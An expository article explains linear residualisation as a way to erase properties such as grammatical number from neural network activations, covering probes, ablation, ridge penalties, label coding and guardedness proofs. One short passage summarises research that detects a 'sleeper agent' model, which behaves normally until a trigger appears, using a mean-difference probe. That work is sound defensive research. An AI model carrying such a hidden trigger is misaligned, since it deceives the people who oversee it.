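# Removing a property from neural network activations by linear residualisation, and what the resulting ablation shows

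## Reading a property from activations and asking whether the network uses it

Linear residualisation is a method for removing a chosen property from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The property might be a word's part of speech, the phoneme in a stretch of sound, or whether a noun is singular or plural. A researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the activations from the property's labels, subtracts the prediction and keeps the remainder. The researcher then gives the remainder to a system that worked with the original activations and measures how much worse it performs, usually to find out whether the network relies on the property. Residualisation is one of several removal methods, or erasers, and the hardest questions about interpreting the results apply to all of them.

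### Activations and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another list, which it passes to the next layer. The list at a given layer for a given input is the activation, which many papers call a "hidden representation" or "hidden state". Much of the early work on erasers used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in masked words. Its standard version has twelve layers, each of which computes 768 numbers for every word or piece of a word in the sentence. The activation for one word at one layer is therefore a vector with 768 dimensions. Language models in 2026 are much larger than BERT, but their activations are also vectors, with more dimensions.

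Grammatical number is a convenient example because English has only two values for it and the verb has to match its subject. In "the girl with the keys locks the door" (adapted from Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*), the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. A model that prefers "locks" to "lock" must have information about the number of "girl". To look for that information, a researcher builds a labelled dataset of activations by running thousands of sentences through the network, saving the activation at the subject's position in some layer, and labelling each one "singular" or "plural".

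A probe is a simple model that learns to predict the label from the activation, while the network's own weights stay frozen. For BERT, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a common kind, logistic regression:

p(singular) = σ(θ·h + b)

Here h is the activation and θ is a vector of 768 weights. The product θ·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Lasri and colleagues found that, at every layer, such a probe removed nearly all uncertainty about a noun's grammatical number (singular or plural). At the position of a masked verb, where the verb itself is hidden, number could not be read at the input and became readable over roughly the first seven layers.

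In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the practice to 2015, when researchers began to fit classifiers to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words. He also gives one reason to keep probes simple. John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes on randomised labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. Nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on these labels as on real properties, while linear probes tended to show a wider gap. A nonlinear probe's high score may therefore reflect the probe more than the network.

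### Means, covariance and projection

Erasers use elementary statistics such as the class mean, which is the average activation over all examples with one label. The difference between two class means is a crude probe, but sometimes a very good one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used it on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. They averaged the activations for prompts in which the model answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along that difference. The score separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an area under the ROC curve above 99 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

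Class means don't show how activations vary around them. Covariance measures whether two coordinates rise and fall together, and for 768 coordinates it is a 768 by 768 table. An invented activation with only two numbers shows why it matters. The second number is a fluctuation n that is unrelated to grammar and takes the values −3, 0 and 3 equally often. The first is n + 1 for singular nouns and n − 1 for plural ones. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. But that coordinate alone doesn't reliably separate singular from plural, because a plural noun with n = 3 scores 2 and a singular one with n = −3 scores −2. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the fluctuation and leaves exactly 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones. A good probe therefore has the weights (1, −1), which point in a different direction from the line between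 the means.

Linear regression fits weighted sums of this sort to numerical targets by choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error. A probe uses regression to predict labels from activations, while residualisation uses it to predict activations from labels and then subtracts the prediction. When there are many inputs and few examples, or when the inputs are strongly correlated, the weights can grow very large and fit noise in the sample. A ridge penalty counters this by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error being minimised. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary regression, and a larger λ pulls the weights towards zero.

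Let u be a direction, represented by a vector of length 1. Projecting h onto u keeps only the part of h that lies along u, which is (u·h)u. Projecting u out of h subtracts that part and leaves h − (u·h)u. A direction that is good for reading a property can be bad for erasing it. In the invented example, a singular noun with n = 3 has the activation (4, 3), and the plural noun with the same n has (2, 3). Projecting out the probe's direction turns them into (3.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 2.5). The old probe now gives both nouns the same score, but their activations still differ, and a new probe could use the difference to tell them apart. Projecting out the line between the class means instead turns both into (0, 3), which removes the information about number.

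### Readable and used

An accurate probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that any later layer uses it. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the network on its original task and then fit a probe to the frozen activations, with the original task playing no further part. The next layer's weights are separate from the probe's and may combine the same 768 numbers in a way that does not depend on θ.

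Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave the clearest early demonstration in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only pairs in which both sentences had singular subjects, about 102,000 of them, so subject number could not help to tell the answers apart. The trained networks were then probed with new sentences that had either singular or plural subjects. Probes with one small hidden layer recovered subject number about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accuracy was about the same for networks trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data. Pretrained word embeddings explained part of this accuracy. With random starting embeddings it fell to between 67 and 71 per cent, again with hardly any difference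 between filtered and unfiltered training. The filter's labels agreed with the reference labels only about 88 per cent of the time, so some plural subjects probably slipped through, but they seem unlikely to explain so close a match.

In BERT, the gap between what can be read from activations and what the network uses varies by layer. A noun's grammatical number remains almost perfectly readable at the noun's position up to the top layer. When Lasri and colleagues erased number there in the first eight layers, BERT chose the wrong verb form more often, but erasing it in higher layers had little effect. By then the information had already reached the verb's position, and BERT no longer used the number still readable at the noun.

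Work on newer models finds similar mismatches between what can be read from activations and what the network uses. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents the expertise it infers in a conversation partner. This attribute was easiest to read at layer 8, where it had no causal effect. Effects began only near layer 36, and the layers that had them carried little readable signal. The study used one model and 28 base conversations, all synthetic, so the exact depths may not generalise.

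Other researchers have examined the readable signal with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied one to a probe for true and false statements, and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m, a small open model, affect the verb when altered. They also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they activated it artificially, but that the model did not normally use for the long-distance agreement they were studying.

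Warnings about the limits of probing are now standard. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses *P*" among the claims that a probe cannot support, and recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. They also warn against concluding from a low score that a property is absent. Lasri and colleagues correctly argue that later layers can use a property from an activation only if it can be extracted from that activation. But their argument covers extraction by any function, whereas a failed linear probe rules out only linear extraction.

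### Two experiments called ablation

Reading a property from a network's activations does not settle whether the network uses it. To investigate that, researchers can remove the property and observe what changes. They call this ablation, a term that covers two experiments that test different things.

In the first kind of experiment, the researcher removes the property from activations collected after the network has run, then fits a separate model to what remains, such as a new probe or a regression onto some other measurement. In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) removed linguistic properties from language-model activations and measured how well the remainder matched fMRI recordings of people listening to a story. Removing any one of the properties made the match significantly worse. Two syntactic properties, one of them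 the depth of the sentence's parse tree, had the largest effect on how the match varied across layers. This is evidence about what the activations share with the brain recordings, and it would hold even if the language model ignored tree depth when predicting words.

The second experiment puts the erased activations back into the network at the layer they came from and runs the remaining layers to produce an output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) named this procedure in the title of their paper, *Amnesic Probing*. The remaining layers differ from a brain regression in two ways. First, their weights are fixed. A regression fitted to erased activations can adapt to whatever traces of the property remain, but as Canby and colleagues stress, the question about the network is whether it already uses the property, not whether further training could teach it to. Second, the later layers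 can use information beyond the edited vector, because attention gives them access to the other words in the sentence. Canby and colleagues edited only BERT's final layer for this reason.

Because of these differences, a faint trace of the property that a newly fitted regression would find may have no effect on the frozen layers above. An unusual activation that such a regression would handle well may also disrupt those layers.

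Elazar and colleagues set out the two inferences on which this literature mainly relies. If performance falls after a property is removed, the network used the property, and if performance holds, it did not. Both inferences assume that removing a property the network uses should harm performance. The second follows directly from that premise, provided the removal worked. The first is the converse of the premise, so it needs a further argument that nothing else about the removal caused the damage. An eraser may remove correlated information along with its target, or produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

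Researchers disagree about which of the two inferences is safer. Ravichander and colleagues accept that a model did not need a property if it keeps its accuracy without it, but they don't accept a loss of accuracy as evidence that the property mattered. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, argue that their own method could never prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding, because the search for its directions may have missed it. Their results also show how the inferences' shared premise can fail. In "the author that admires the teacher is happy", the verb "admires" also indicates the subject's number. Pushing the activation at "author" towards the plural had no effect on BERT's choice between "is" and "are" in such sentences. When the subject was the only cue, the same kind of intervention in the lower layers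 brought accuracy close to zero.

A network may use a property even when removing it from the activations does not reduce accuracy. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read nesting depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67, and removing the directions they used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the network encodes depth but does not use it for prediction. However, when they intervened inside the attention computation, the depth and distance directions helped determine which bracket the closing bracket attends to.

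## Fitting a linear map from the labels and subtracting its prediction

All of these experiments need some way of removing the property, and residualisation does it with one linear regression. The researcher arranges the activations in a table X, with a row for each example and a column for each coordinate (768 columns for BERT). A second table, Z, holds the labels. For a property with a handful of categories the usual choice is one-hot coding: Z has a column for each category, and each row has a 1 in the column of its own category and 0 in the others. The procedure is then:

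1. Fit a linear regression that predicts X from Z. The result is a table of weights B that brings ZB as close to X as possible in total squared error.
2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves X − ZB.
3. If wanted, add the average activation of the whole dataset back to every row.

Restoring the average matters when the activations are passed to the network's frozen layers, which would otherwise receive activations centred on zero instead of on their usual average. A newly fitted probe is unaffected because its constant term can absorb the shift.

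### From label to activation

The regression runs in the opposite direction to a probe's, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out in a blog post that writes the whole procedure as one formula. For an example with activation x and label row z, the erased activation is

x′ = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − z̄)

Σ_XZ holds the covariances between the activation's coordinates and the columns of Z, and Σ_ZZ holds the covariances among the columns of Z. The superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse, which is a kind of division for matrices that still works when some columns are redundant. One-hot columns are redundant because they always add up to 1. Subtracting the average label z̄ from the label inside the bracket leaves the overall mean of the activations unchanged.

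This formula doesn't use the covariances among the activation's coordinates, so a researcher could regress each of BERT's 768 coordinates on the labels separately. A probe's weights do depend on these covariances, which is why the good probe in the previous section's invented example had the weights (1, −1). The activations in that example were (n + 1, n) for singular nouns and (n − 1, n) for plural ones, where n is the fluctuation. A regression on the labels predicts (1, 0) for singular and (−1, 0) for plural, and subtracting these predictions leaves (n, n) for both. Residualisation therefore keeps the fluctuation in the first coordinate, which projecting out the line between the class means destroyed by setting that coordinate to zero for every noun.

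With one-hot labels, each example's row of Z selects a single row of B, so the regression predicts the same vector for every member of a class. Ordinary least squares minimises the total squared distance between that vector and the activations in the class, which makes the vector their mean. Residualisation therefore subtracts from every activation the mean of its class.

In an example with four nouns whose activations have two numbers each, the singular mean is (2, 1), the plural mean is (6, 3) and the overall mean is (4, 2).

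| Noun | Activation | Minus class mean | Plus overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| singular | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | (5, 1) |
| plural | (5, 4) | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| plural | (7, 2) | (1, −1) | (5, 1) |

Before the subtraction, the first coordinate alone separated singular from plural. Afterwards, both classes consist of the same two points, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. The subtraction shifts every point in a class by the same amount, so the classes ended up identical only because they already had the same shape, which is unusual. If the plural nouns had been more widely scattered around their mean than the singular nouns, they would have stayed more widely scattered.

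For a property with two values, EleutherAI's formula reduces to x′ = x + (p − z)δ, where δ is the plural mean minus the singular mean, z is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and p is the proportion of plurals. In the table, δ is (4, 2) and p is one half, so each class moves half of δ towards the other. If only a tenth of the nouns were plural, the plurals would move nine tenths of δ and the singulars one tenth, and the two means would meet at the overall average.

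### Where the method comes from

Statisticians were subtracting regression predictions long before anyone did it to a neural network. They did it to control for a confound, a variable that could explain an association between two others. Confound regression relies on a result that the economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved in 1933: subtracting a time trend from every variable before a regression gives the same coefficients as including the trend in the regression.

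Variance partitioning is a related method that leaves the data unchanged. The analyst predicts an outcome from one set of features, from a second set, and from both together, then credits the first set with the joint model's improvement over the second set alone. *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings* (Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1992 paper on ecological data for the method and finds it more robust than the residual method in simulations. But variance partitioning produces only a number, so it gives researchers no modified activations to cluster, probe again or put back into the network.

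Later studies credit *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition* (Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe, 2022) with using this method on network embeddings. Toneva and colleagues studied meaning that arises only when words combine. For example, "Mary finished the apple" implies eating, although no word in it means "eat". ELMo, a language model older than BERT, computes a context embedding that summarises the words so far, but much of that summary is a record of the individual words. To remove this record, Toneva and colleagues joined the fixed embeddings of 25 consecutive words into one vector, fitted a linear map from it to the context embedding, and subtracted the map's prediction from that embedding. The 25 words included the one just after the context, because a model trained to predict the next word already encodes partial information about it.

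Toneva and colleagues called the remainder a "supra-word embedding" and used it to predict brain recordings. The name is slightly too strong, because the remainder may contain nonlinear transformations of single words as well as composed meaning. As they acknowledge, the regression accounts only for linear dependence, and ELMo may transform a word nonlinearly without combining it with other words.

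Oota and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the 25 word embeddings with a label such as tense or tree depth. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, 2026) applies it to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two models that compute an activation for each short frame of recorded speech. To test whether these models encode words or only the sounds that make them up, Huo and Dunbar subtracted the part of each activation predicted from the frame's phoneme. For a stricter test, they also used diphones and triphones, which are a phoneme plus one or both of its neighbours.

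Some researchers subtract one property to see another more clearly. Al Ahbabi, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Speech Embeddings for Tone Classification*, regressed speech embeddings on transcript embeddings and used the remainder to classify tone of voice. With HuBERT's embeddings of business sentences, the accuracy of a linear classifier rose from 32 to 87 per cent. The transcript embedding was a long vector, but it behaved much like a category, because the dataset had 132 sentences, each synthesised in the same 12 tones, and all 12 recordings of a sentence share one transcript. An unpenalised regression with enough text dimensions can give every sentence its own prediction, which amounts to subtracting that sentence's average over the 12 tones. The average contains nothing that distinguishes one tone from another, because every sentence occurs in every tone, a balance that few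 natural datasets have.

### What the ridge penalty leaves behind

Toneva and colleagues had good reason to use ridge regression. ELMo's context embedding has 512 numbers. If each word embedding is the same size, 25 of them make 12,800 inputs, but the chapter their participants read had only 5,176 words. With more inputs than examples, an unpenalised regression can reproduce every context embedding in the fitting data exactly, leaving a remainder of zero. Later studies kept the penalty for properties with one column or a few dozen, which need it much less.

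Its effect on one-hot labels is easy to work out. Take activations with an overall mean of zero and a class of n examples whose mean is m. This m is the class's offset, the displacement that residualisation should remove. Ridge regression chooses the vector b that minimises

Σ‖xᵢ − b‖² + λ‖b‖²

where the sum runs over the n examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives (n + λ)b = Σxᵢ = nm, so the regression predicts b = nm/(n + λ), slightly less than the class mean. Subtracting it leaves the class with the mean

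m − nm/(n + λ) = λm/(n + λ)

A fraction λ/(n + λ) of the offset survives, and the fraction is larger for smaller classes.

| Examples in class | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Software that fits an unpenalised constant as well measures the offsets from a slightly different centre, but the fractions stay the same.

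The same penalty can remove almost all of a common category's offset but very little of a rare one's. With λ = 100, a part of speech with 10,000 examples keeps 1 per cent of its offset, while one with 10 examples keeps 91 per cent. Even a small remainder can matter, because it points in the same direction as the original offset, and a new probe may detect it easily if the activations vary little in that direction.

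Choosing λ by cross-validation, which is common, does not solve this. Cross-validation selects the penalty that best predicts unseen activations, and that penalty is large when the property explains little of their variance. Tuning therefore tends to leave a larger fraction of the property behind when its effect was weak to begin with. Suppose differences between categories account for 1 per cent of the variance in some coordinate. The best penalty for prediction is then roughly 99, the ratio of the remaining variance to the variance between categories, and a category with 99 examples keeps half of its offset.

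Schultheiß and colleagues compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression on simulated features whose overlap they controlled. They found that ordinary least squares came closer to the truth, and they reached the same ranking on brain recordings. They warn that the ridge penalty can leave shared information in place.

Huo and Dunbar searched for a small penalty, between 1 and 0.0001, and described their goal as estimating the mean for each phoneme with a little regularisation. In that range the penalty hardly matters for common phonemes. It could matter for triphones, since one that occurs in a single frame keeps half its offset at λ = 1. Removing the penalty would not help there, because the mean of a single frame is the frame itself, and subtracting it removes the whole activation. Huo and Dunbar stopped at sequences of three phonemes to avoid unreliable fits of this sort.

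A reported λ is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the loss sums or averages the squared errors. Oota and colleagues write their objective as a sum over 8,267 words and report penalties between 0.1 and 0.001, which are negligible at that scale. If their software averaged the errors, a penalty of 0.1 would be equivalent to 827 on the summed loss, enough to leave half the offset of a one-hot class of 827 words in the activations.

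### How to code the labels

One-hot coding lets the linear map predict a separate mean for each category. A single column of numbers is more restrictive, because it forces the predictions for all categories onto a straight line. Suppose three equally large classes have the codes 0, 1 and 2, and their means along some coordinate are 0, 1 and 0. The rise from the first class to the second cancels the fall from the second to the third, so the best-fitting line is flat and predicts 1/3 for every example. Subtracting 1/3 and then adding back the overall mean, which is also 1/3, leaves the activations unchanged. With one-hot labels, the same procedure would have removed the differences between the class means completely.

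Leaving out the regression's constant term can be worse. The line then has to pass through the origin, and its best slope for the same three classes is 1/5. Subtracting its predictions moves the class means to 0, 0.8 and −0.4, so the classes coded 0 and 2, which had identical means before the subtraction, now have different ones.

With two classes, the choice of codes matters only if the regression has no constant term, because with one it predicts the class means for any two distinct codes. In the worked example, if singular is coded as 0 and plural as 1 with no constant term, the regression's only weight vector is the plural mean, (6, 3). Subtracting the prediction moves the plural nouns to (−1, 1) and (1, −1) but leaves the singular nouns at (1, 2) and (3, 0). The sum of the two coordinates still separates the classes perfectly, since it is 0 for every plural and 3 for every singular.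 Centring both the labels and the activations beforehand avoids the problem.

Oota and colleagues describe the label input as a matrix with one row per word and a single column. Their formula has no constant term, and they mention no centring at this step. Four of their six properties had two classes: tense, subject number, object number and the sequence of top-level constituents, which they had regrouped from 20 classes. A single column is enough for these if the regression had a constant or the data were centred. Sentence length and tree depth had three classes each, also after regrouping, and the paper does not give the numbers used to code them. If the codes followed the natural order, the regression removed the linear trend with length or depth from the activations and left any nonlinear dependence.

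The evidence suggests that the removal left little of either property. Average probe accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent for sentence length and from 77 to 42 per cent for tree depth. Oota and colleagues put chance at 43 and 50 per cent, respectively. One-hot labels would have settled the question and required only two extra columns.

Numeric properties raise the same difficulty. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) removed concreteness, word frequency, word length and spelling similarity from word embeddings, one at a time, each as a single numeric column. It states the assumption behind this, that the embedding depends linearly on the property. Under this assumption, one more point of concreteness shifts the embedding by the same vector whether the word is "justice" or "hammer". A researcher who doubts this can add a column for the square of the score,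 or cut the scale into bins and treat the bins as categories. Each extra column removes more of the property's trace but also lets the regression fit more noise.

### What the subtraction takes for granted

Even if the labels are coded perfectly, residualisation subtracts the same vector from every member of a class. The remainder is the activation without the property only if the property added that same vector to whatever else each activation encodes. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026), a study of fake-speech detectors, makes an assumption of this kind explicit by modelling the average response to a label in a dataset as c + s + e, where c is common to all conditions, s depends only on the dataset and e depends only on the label. The study isolates e and residualisation removes it, but both require e to be the same in every context. If fake speech changes the activations in one way for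 studio recordings and in another for telephone calls, a single average will not match the change in either.

How far real activations are additive has to be measured. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) modelled image embeddings as a sum of one vector for each attribute value in the picture, then examined what was left over. In two vision models and three datasets, the leftover variance was spread over many directions, with none dominating. This is mildly encouraging because it rules out one large pattern that the additive model misses, but the leftover variance could still carry information about the attributes.

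The assumption is less plausible for labels that describe whole sentences. For every property except sentence length, Oota and colleagues gave all the words in a sentence the same label, so the first word of a deeply nested sentence is labelled "deep". But they fed BERT only the current word and up to 20 before it, so the activation at the first word could hold at most a prediction of the nesting to come. By the last word, the input included the whole sentence. A single vector for "deep" averages over these situations, so the subtraction probably removes too much from early words and too little from late ones.

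The labels must also be correct, because a small share of wrong labels leaves a larger share of the difference between classes in place. Take two equally common classes with a fraction ε of the labels flipped at random in each direction. The mislabelled examples pull the estimated class means towards each other, which shrinks the estimated difference to (1 − 2ε) of its true size. The subtraction then moves the mislabelled examples in the wrong direction, which reduces the average correction by another factor of (1 − 2ε). The difference between the true class means is therefore left at 1 − (1 − 2ε)², or 4ε(1 − ε), of its original size. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, 19 per cent of the difference remains. Random errors at the rate of Ravichander and colleagues' automatic labels, about 12 per cent, would leave 42 per cent. Automatic labelling is common in this field; Oota and colleagues,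 for instance, used a standard parsing library.

Many researchers fit the regression on some examples and subtract its predictions from others, so that it doesn't fit noise in the activations it will change. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) fitted a map from static word embeddings to a language model's activations on training items only, then applied it to all items. Cross-fitting ensures that the prediction for every example comes from a regression fitted without that example. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) divided its data into five parts and residualised each part with a regression fitted to the other four, keeping related rows in the same part. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) cross-fitted a separate regression for each dimension of its text embeddings. These methods work only if the property is related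 to the activations in the same way in the examples used for fitting as in the examples it will be removed from.

Huo and Dunbar's experiment shows how removal can be incomplete when the map is fitted on only some of the frames it is applied to. They were studying information about words, and some words, such as "a" and "I", consist of a single phoneme, so subtracting the phoneme's mean might remove the word as well. To prevent this, they left the frames of such words out of the regression but still subtracted its predictions from them. A linear probe trained on the result identified the phoneme in roughly 27 to 30 per cent of frames in most middle layers, compared with 11.6 per cent for always guessing the most common phoneme. When they put the excluded frames back into the regression, the probe's accuracy fell below 16 per cent in the first ten layers of both models. They tentatively suggest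 that some phoneme occurs unusually often as a word of its own, so its mean over the remaining frames was a poor estimate of its mean over all of them.

Finally, residualisation needs a label for every activation it changes, because the label determines what to subtract. Annotated story and speech corpora provide these labels, but a system that has to erase phonemes from new recordings would not have them. Huo and Dunbar call the need for time-aligned phoneme labels the greatest obstacle to using their method in practice. They suggest using inferred labels instead, which would bring back the problem of labelling errors. *LEACE* (2023) introduced an eraser that needs labels only during fitting, and *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) used it for the removal step in an experiment otherwise modelled on those of Toneva, Oota and their colleagues.

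## What linear removal guarantees and what survives it

With one-hot labels and no ridge penalty, residualisation gives every class the same average activation. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to defeat linear probes. But classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways, which a slightly more flexible model that takes the erased activations as input may easily detect.

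### Equal averages and the constant guess

A linear predictor computes b + Wx from an activation x. The theorem compares it with a constant guess, which ignores x. If 70 per cent of the nouns in a dataset are singular, the best constant guess for an ordinary probe is a 0.7 probability of "singular" for every noun. The comparison uses a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. The loss must be convex, meaning that the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their separate penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises.

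The following conditions are equivalent, so activations that meet one of them meet them all:

1. The activations linearly guard the property, meaning that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever the convex loss.
2. Every class has the same mean activation.
3. Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every column of the one-hot labels.
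4. Every linear function of the activation has the same average in every class.

It takes only a few lines to prove that equal means imply guardedness. Let μ be the mean that all classes share, and take any linear predictor and any class z. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Applied to the examples in class z, it gives

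E[L(b + Wx, z) | z] ≥ L(b + W·E[x | z], z) = L(b + Wμ, z)

The left-hand side is the predictor's average loss on the class. The right-hand side is the loss on that class from always predicting b + Wμ. This prediction is the same for every class because μ is. Averaging over the classes shows that the constant prediction does at least as well as the predictor. Linearity is needed only to make the predictor's average output over a class equal its output for the class's average activation.

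For the converse, suppose there are two classes and a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. Let z be 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. Moving the probe's weights from zero to a small vector w changes the loss by approximately −w·Cov(x, z). If the covariance were nonzero, a small w in its direction would lower the loss, so the covariance must be zero. The class means are then equal, because the covariance of x with the column for class j is that class's frequency times the difference between its mean and the overall mean.

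The guarantee is narrower for numeric properties such as word frequency, where zero covariance ensures only that no linear regression has lower squared error than always predicting the average.

The guarantee holds exactly on the data used to compute the class means and only approximately on other data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* using LEACE, which equalises the class means with a projection. They erased attributes such as smiling from four image models' activations on photographs of faces. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear probes always had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of exactly 0.5, the value for guessing. On new faces, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554.

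Sampling error in the means can produce a gap of this sort. Suppose the activations have 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1 within both classes, and a researcher estimates the class means from 5,000 singular and 5,000 plural nouns. In each coordinate, the error in the estimated difference between the means has a variance of 1/5,000 + 1/5,000 = 0.0004. Over 768 coordinates, the squared errors add up to a squared distance of about 0.31, so residualisation leaves the classes about 0.55 standard deviations apart on new nouns. If the activations are normally distributed, the best possible linear probe then classifies about 61 per cent of new nouns correctly. For LEACE, He and colleagues also found that the squared distance grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples.

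### Spread, and accuracy above chance

Suppose one coordinate takes the values −1 and +1 for singular nouns and −3 and +3 for plural nouns. Both means are zero, so residualisation changes nothing, and the theorem applies. But the two classes still differ in spread, so squaring the coordinate gives 1 for every singular noun and 9 for every plural one.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to predictors that use powers and products of the coordinates. A predictor limited to squares and pairwise products cannot beat a constant guess if the classes have the same means and covariances. For predictors of degree N, the classes must have the same average for every product of up to N coordinates. Residualisation ensures this only for N = 1. To find out how much neural networks can learn from the remaining differences between classes, Quirke and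 Belrose equalised the class means of three image datasets and trained classifiers on the result. The networks learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss whatever their architecture, and making them wider or deeper barely changed the effect.

In the spread example, a single cut-off at −2 classifies three of the four values correctly. The theorem allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. It counts each mistake once, however large. Squared error depends on the size of the mistake, and a more symmetrical example shows the difference. Suppose the singular nouns have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the plural nouns 1, 1 and −2. Both means are again zero, but a rule that calls every positive value plural gets four of the six right. With singular coded as −1 and plural as +1, the prediction wx has a total squared error of 6 + 12w², which is smallest at w = 0. The two misclassified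 nouns are twice as far from zero as the other four, so they cancel the benefit of getting those four right. Logistic regression also settles on w = 0 here, whereas a direct search for the most accurate threshold could find the one at zero.

This gap between loss and accuracy can be very large. For example, if 99 singular nouns lie at −1 and one lies at 99, and the plural nouns have the same values with the signs reversed, the two means are equal, yet a threshold at zero classifies 99 per cent of the nouns correctly. Equal means rule out only perfect separation by a threshold, because if every singular noun lay below the threshold and every plural noun above it, the means would differ.

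*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) points out another way that a low loss threshold can hide high accuracy when guardedness is only approximate. A classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability just above one half has almost the same loss as guessing, although it never makes a mistake. The paper therefore defines a separate version of guardedness based on accuracy.

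### Differences that cancel across subgroups

Class means can also coincide because a property affects the activations in opposite ways in different subgroups. In the following invented example, the second coordinate records whether a noun is the subject or object of its sentence.

| Noun | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| singular | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| plural | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Singular and plural nouns each average (0, 0), so residualisation leaves all four points where they are. But the first coordinate is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural subjects, and these signs are reversed for objects. Multiplying the two coordinates therefore still recovers number perfectly.

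Real activations are unlikely to cancel so neatly on their own, but an eraser can force them to. He and colleagues studied this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The activations were still meant to be useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung, and the two go together: 88 per cent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The covariance between the activation x and tube status z splits into parts:

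Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of images with a collapsed lung. The subscript 1 refers to those images and 0 to the others. Within each group, c is the covariance between activation and tube status, ρ is the share of images with a tube, and μ is the mean activation. The last term exists because tubes and collapsed lungs occur together.

Linear erasure sets the total covariance between the activations and tube status to zero. If the erased activations still differ on average between the two diagnoses, the between-group part of that covariance is not zero, so the covariances within the groups have to offset it. Tube status then remains linearly readable in at least one group. He and colleagues conclude that when two properties are associated, no eraser can remove every linear trace of the first, both overall and within the groups defined by the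 second, without also removing every linear trace of the second.

They tested this by fitting LEACE to an X-ray model's activations for one set of patients, training probes and small neural networks to detect tubes in a second set, and evaluating them on a third. These detectors also received each patient's diagnosis. Within diagnosis groups, erasure reduced the better detector's AUROC for tube status from 0.870 to 0.771, and logistic regression's from 0.822 to 0.606. A test that ignored the groups would have missed the problem, because without the diagnosis as an input, the best detector reached 0.804 on the erased activations, below the 0.886 obtainable from the diagnosis alone.

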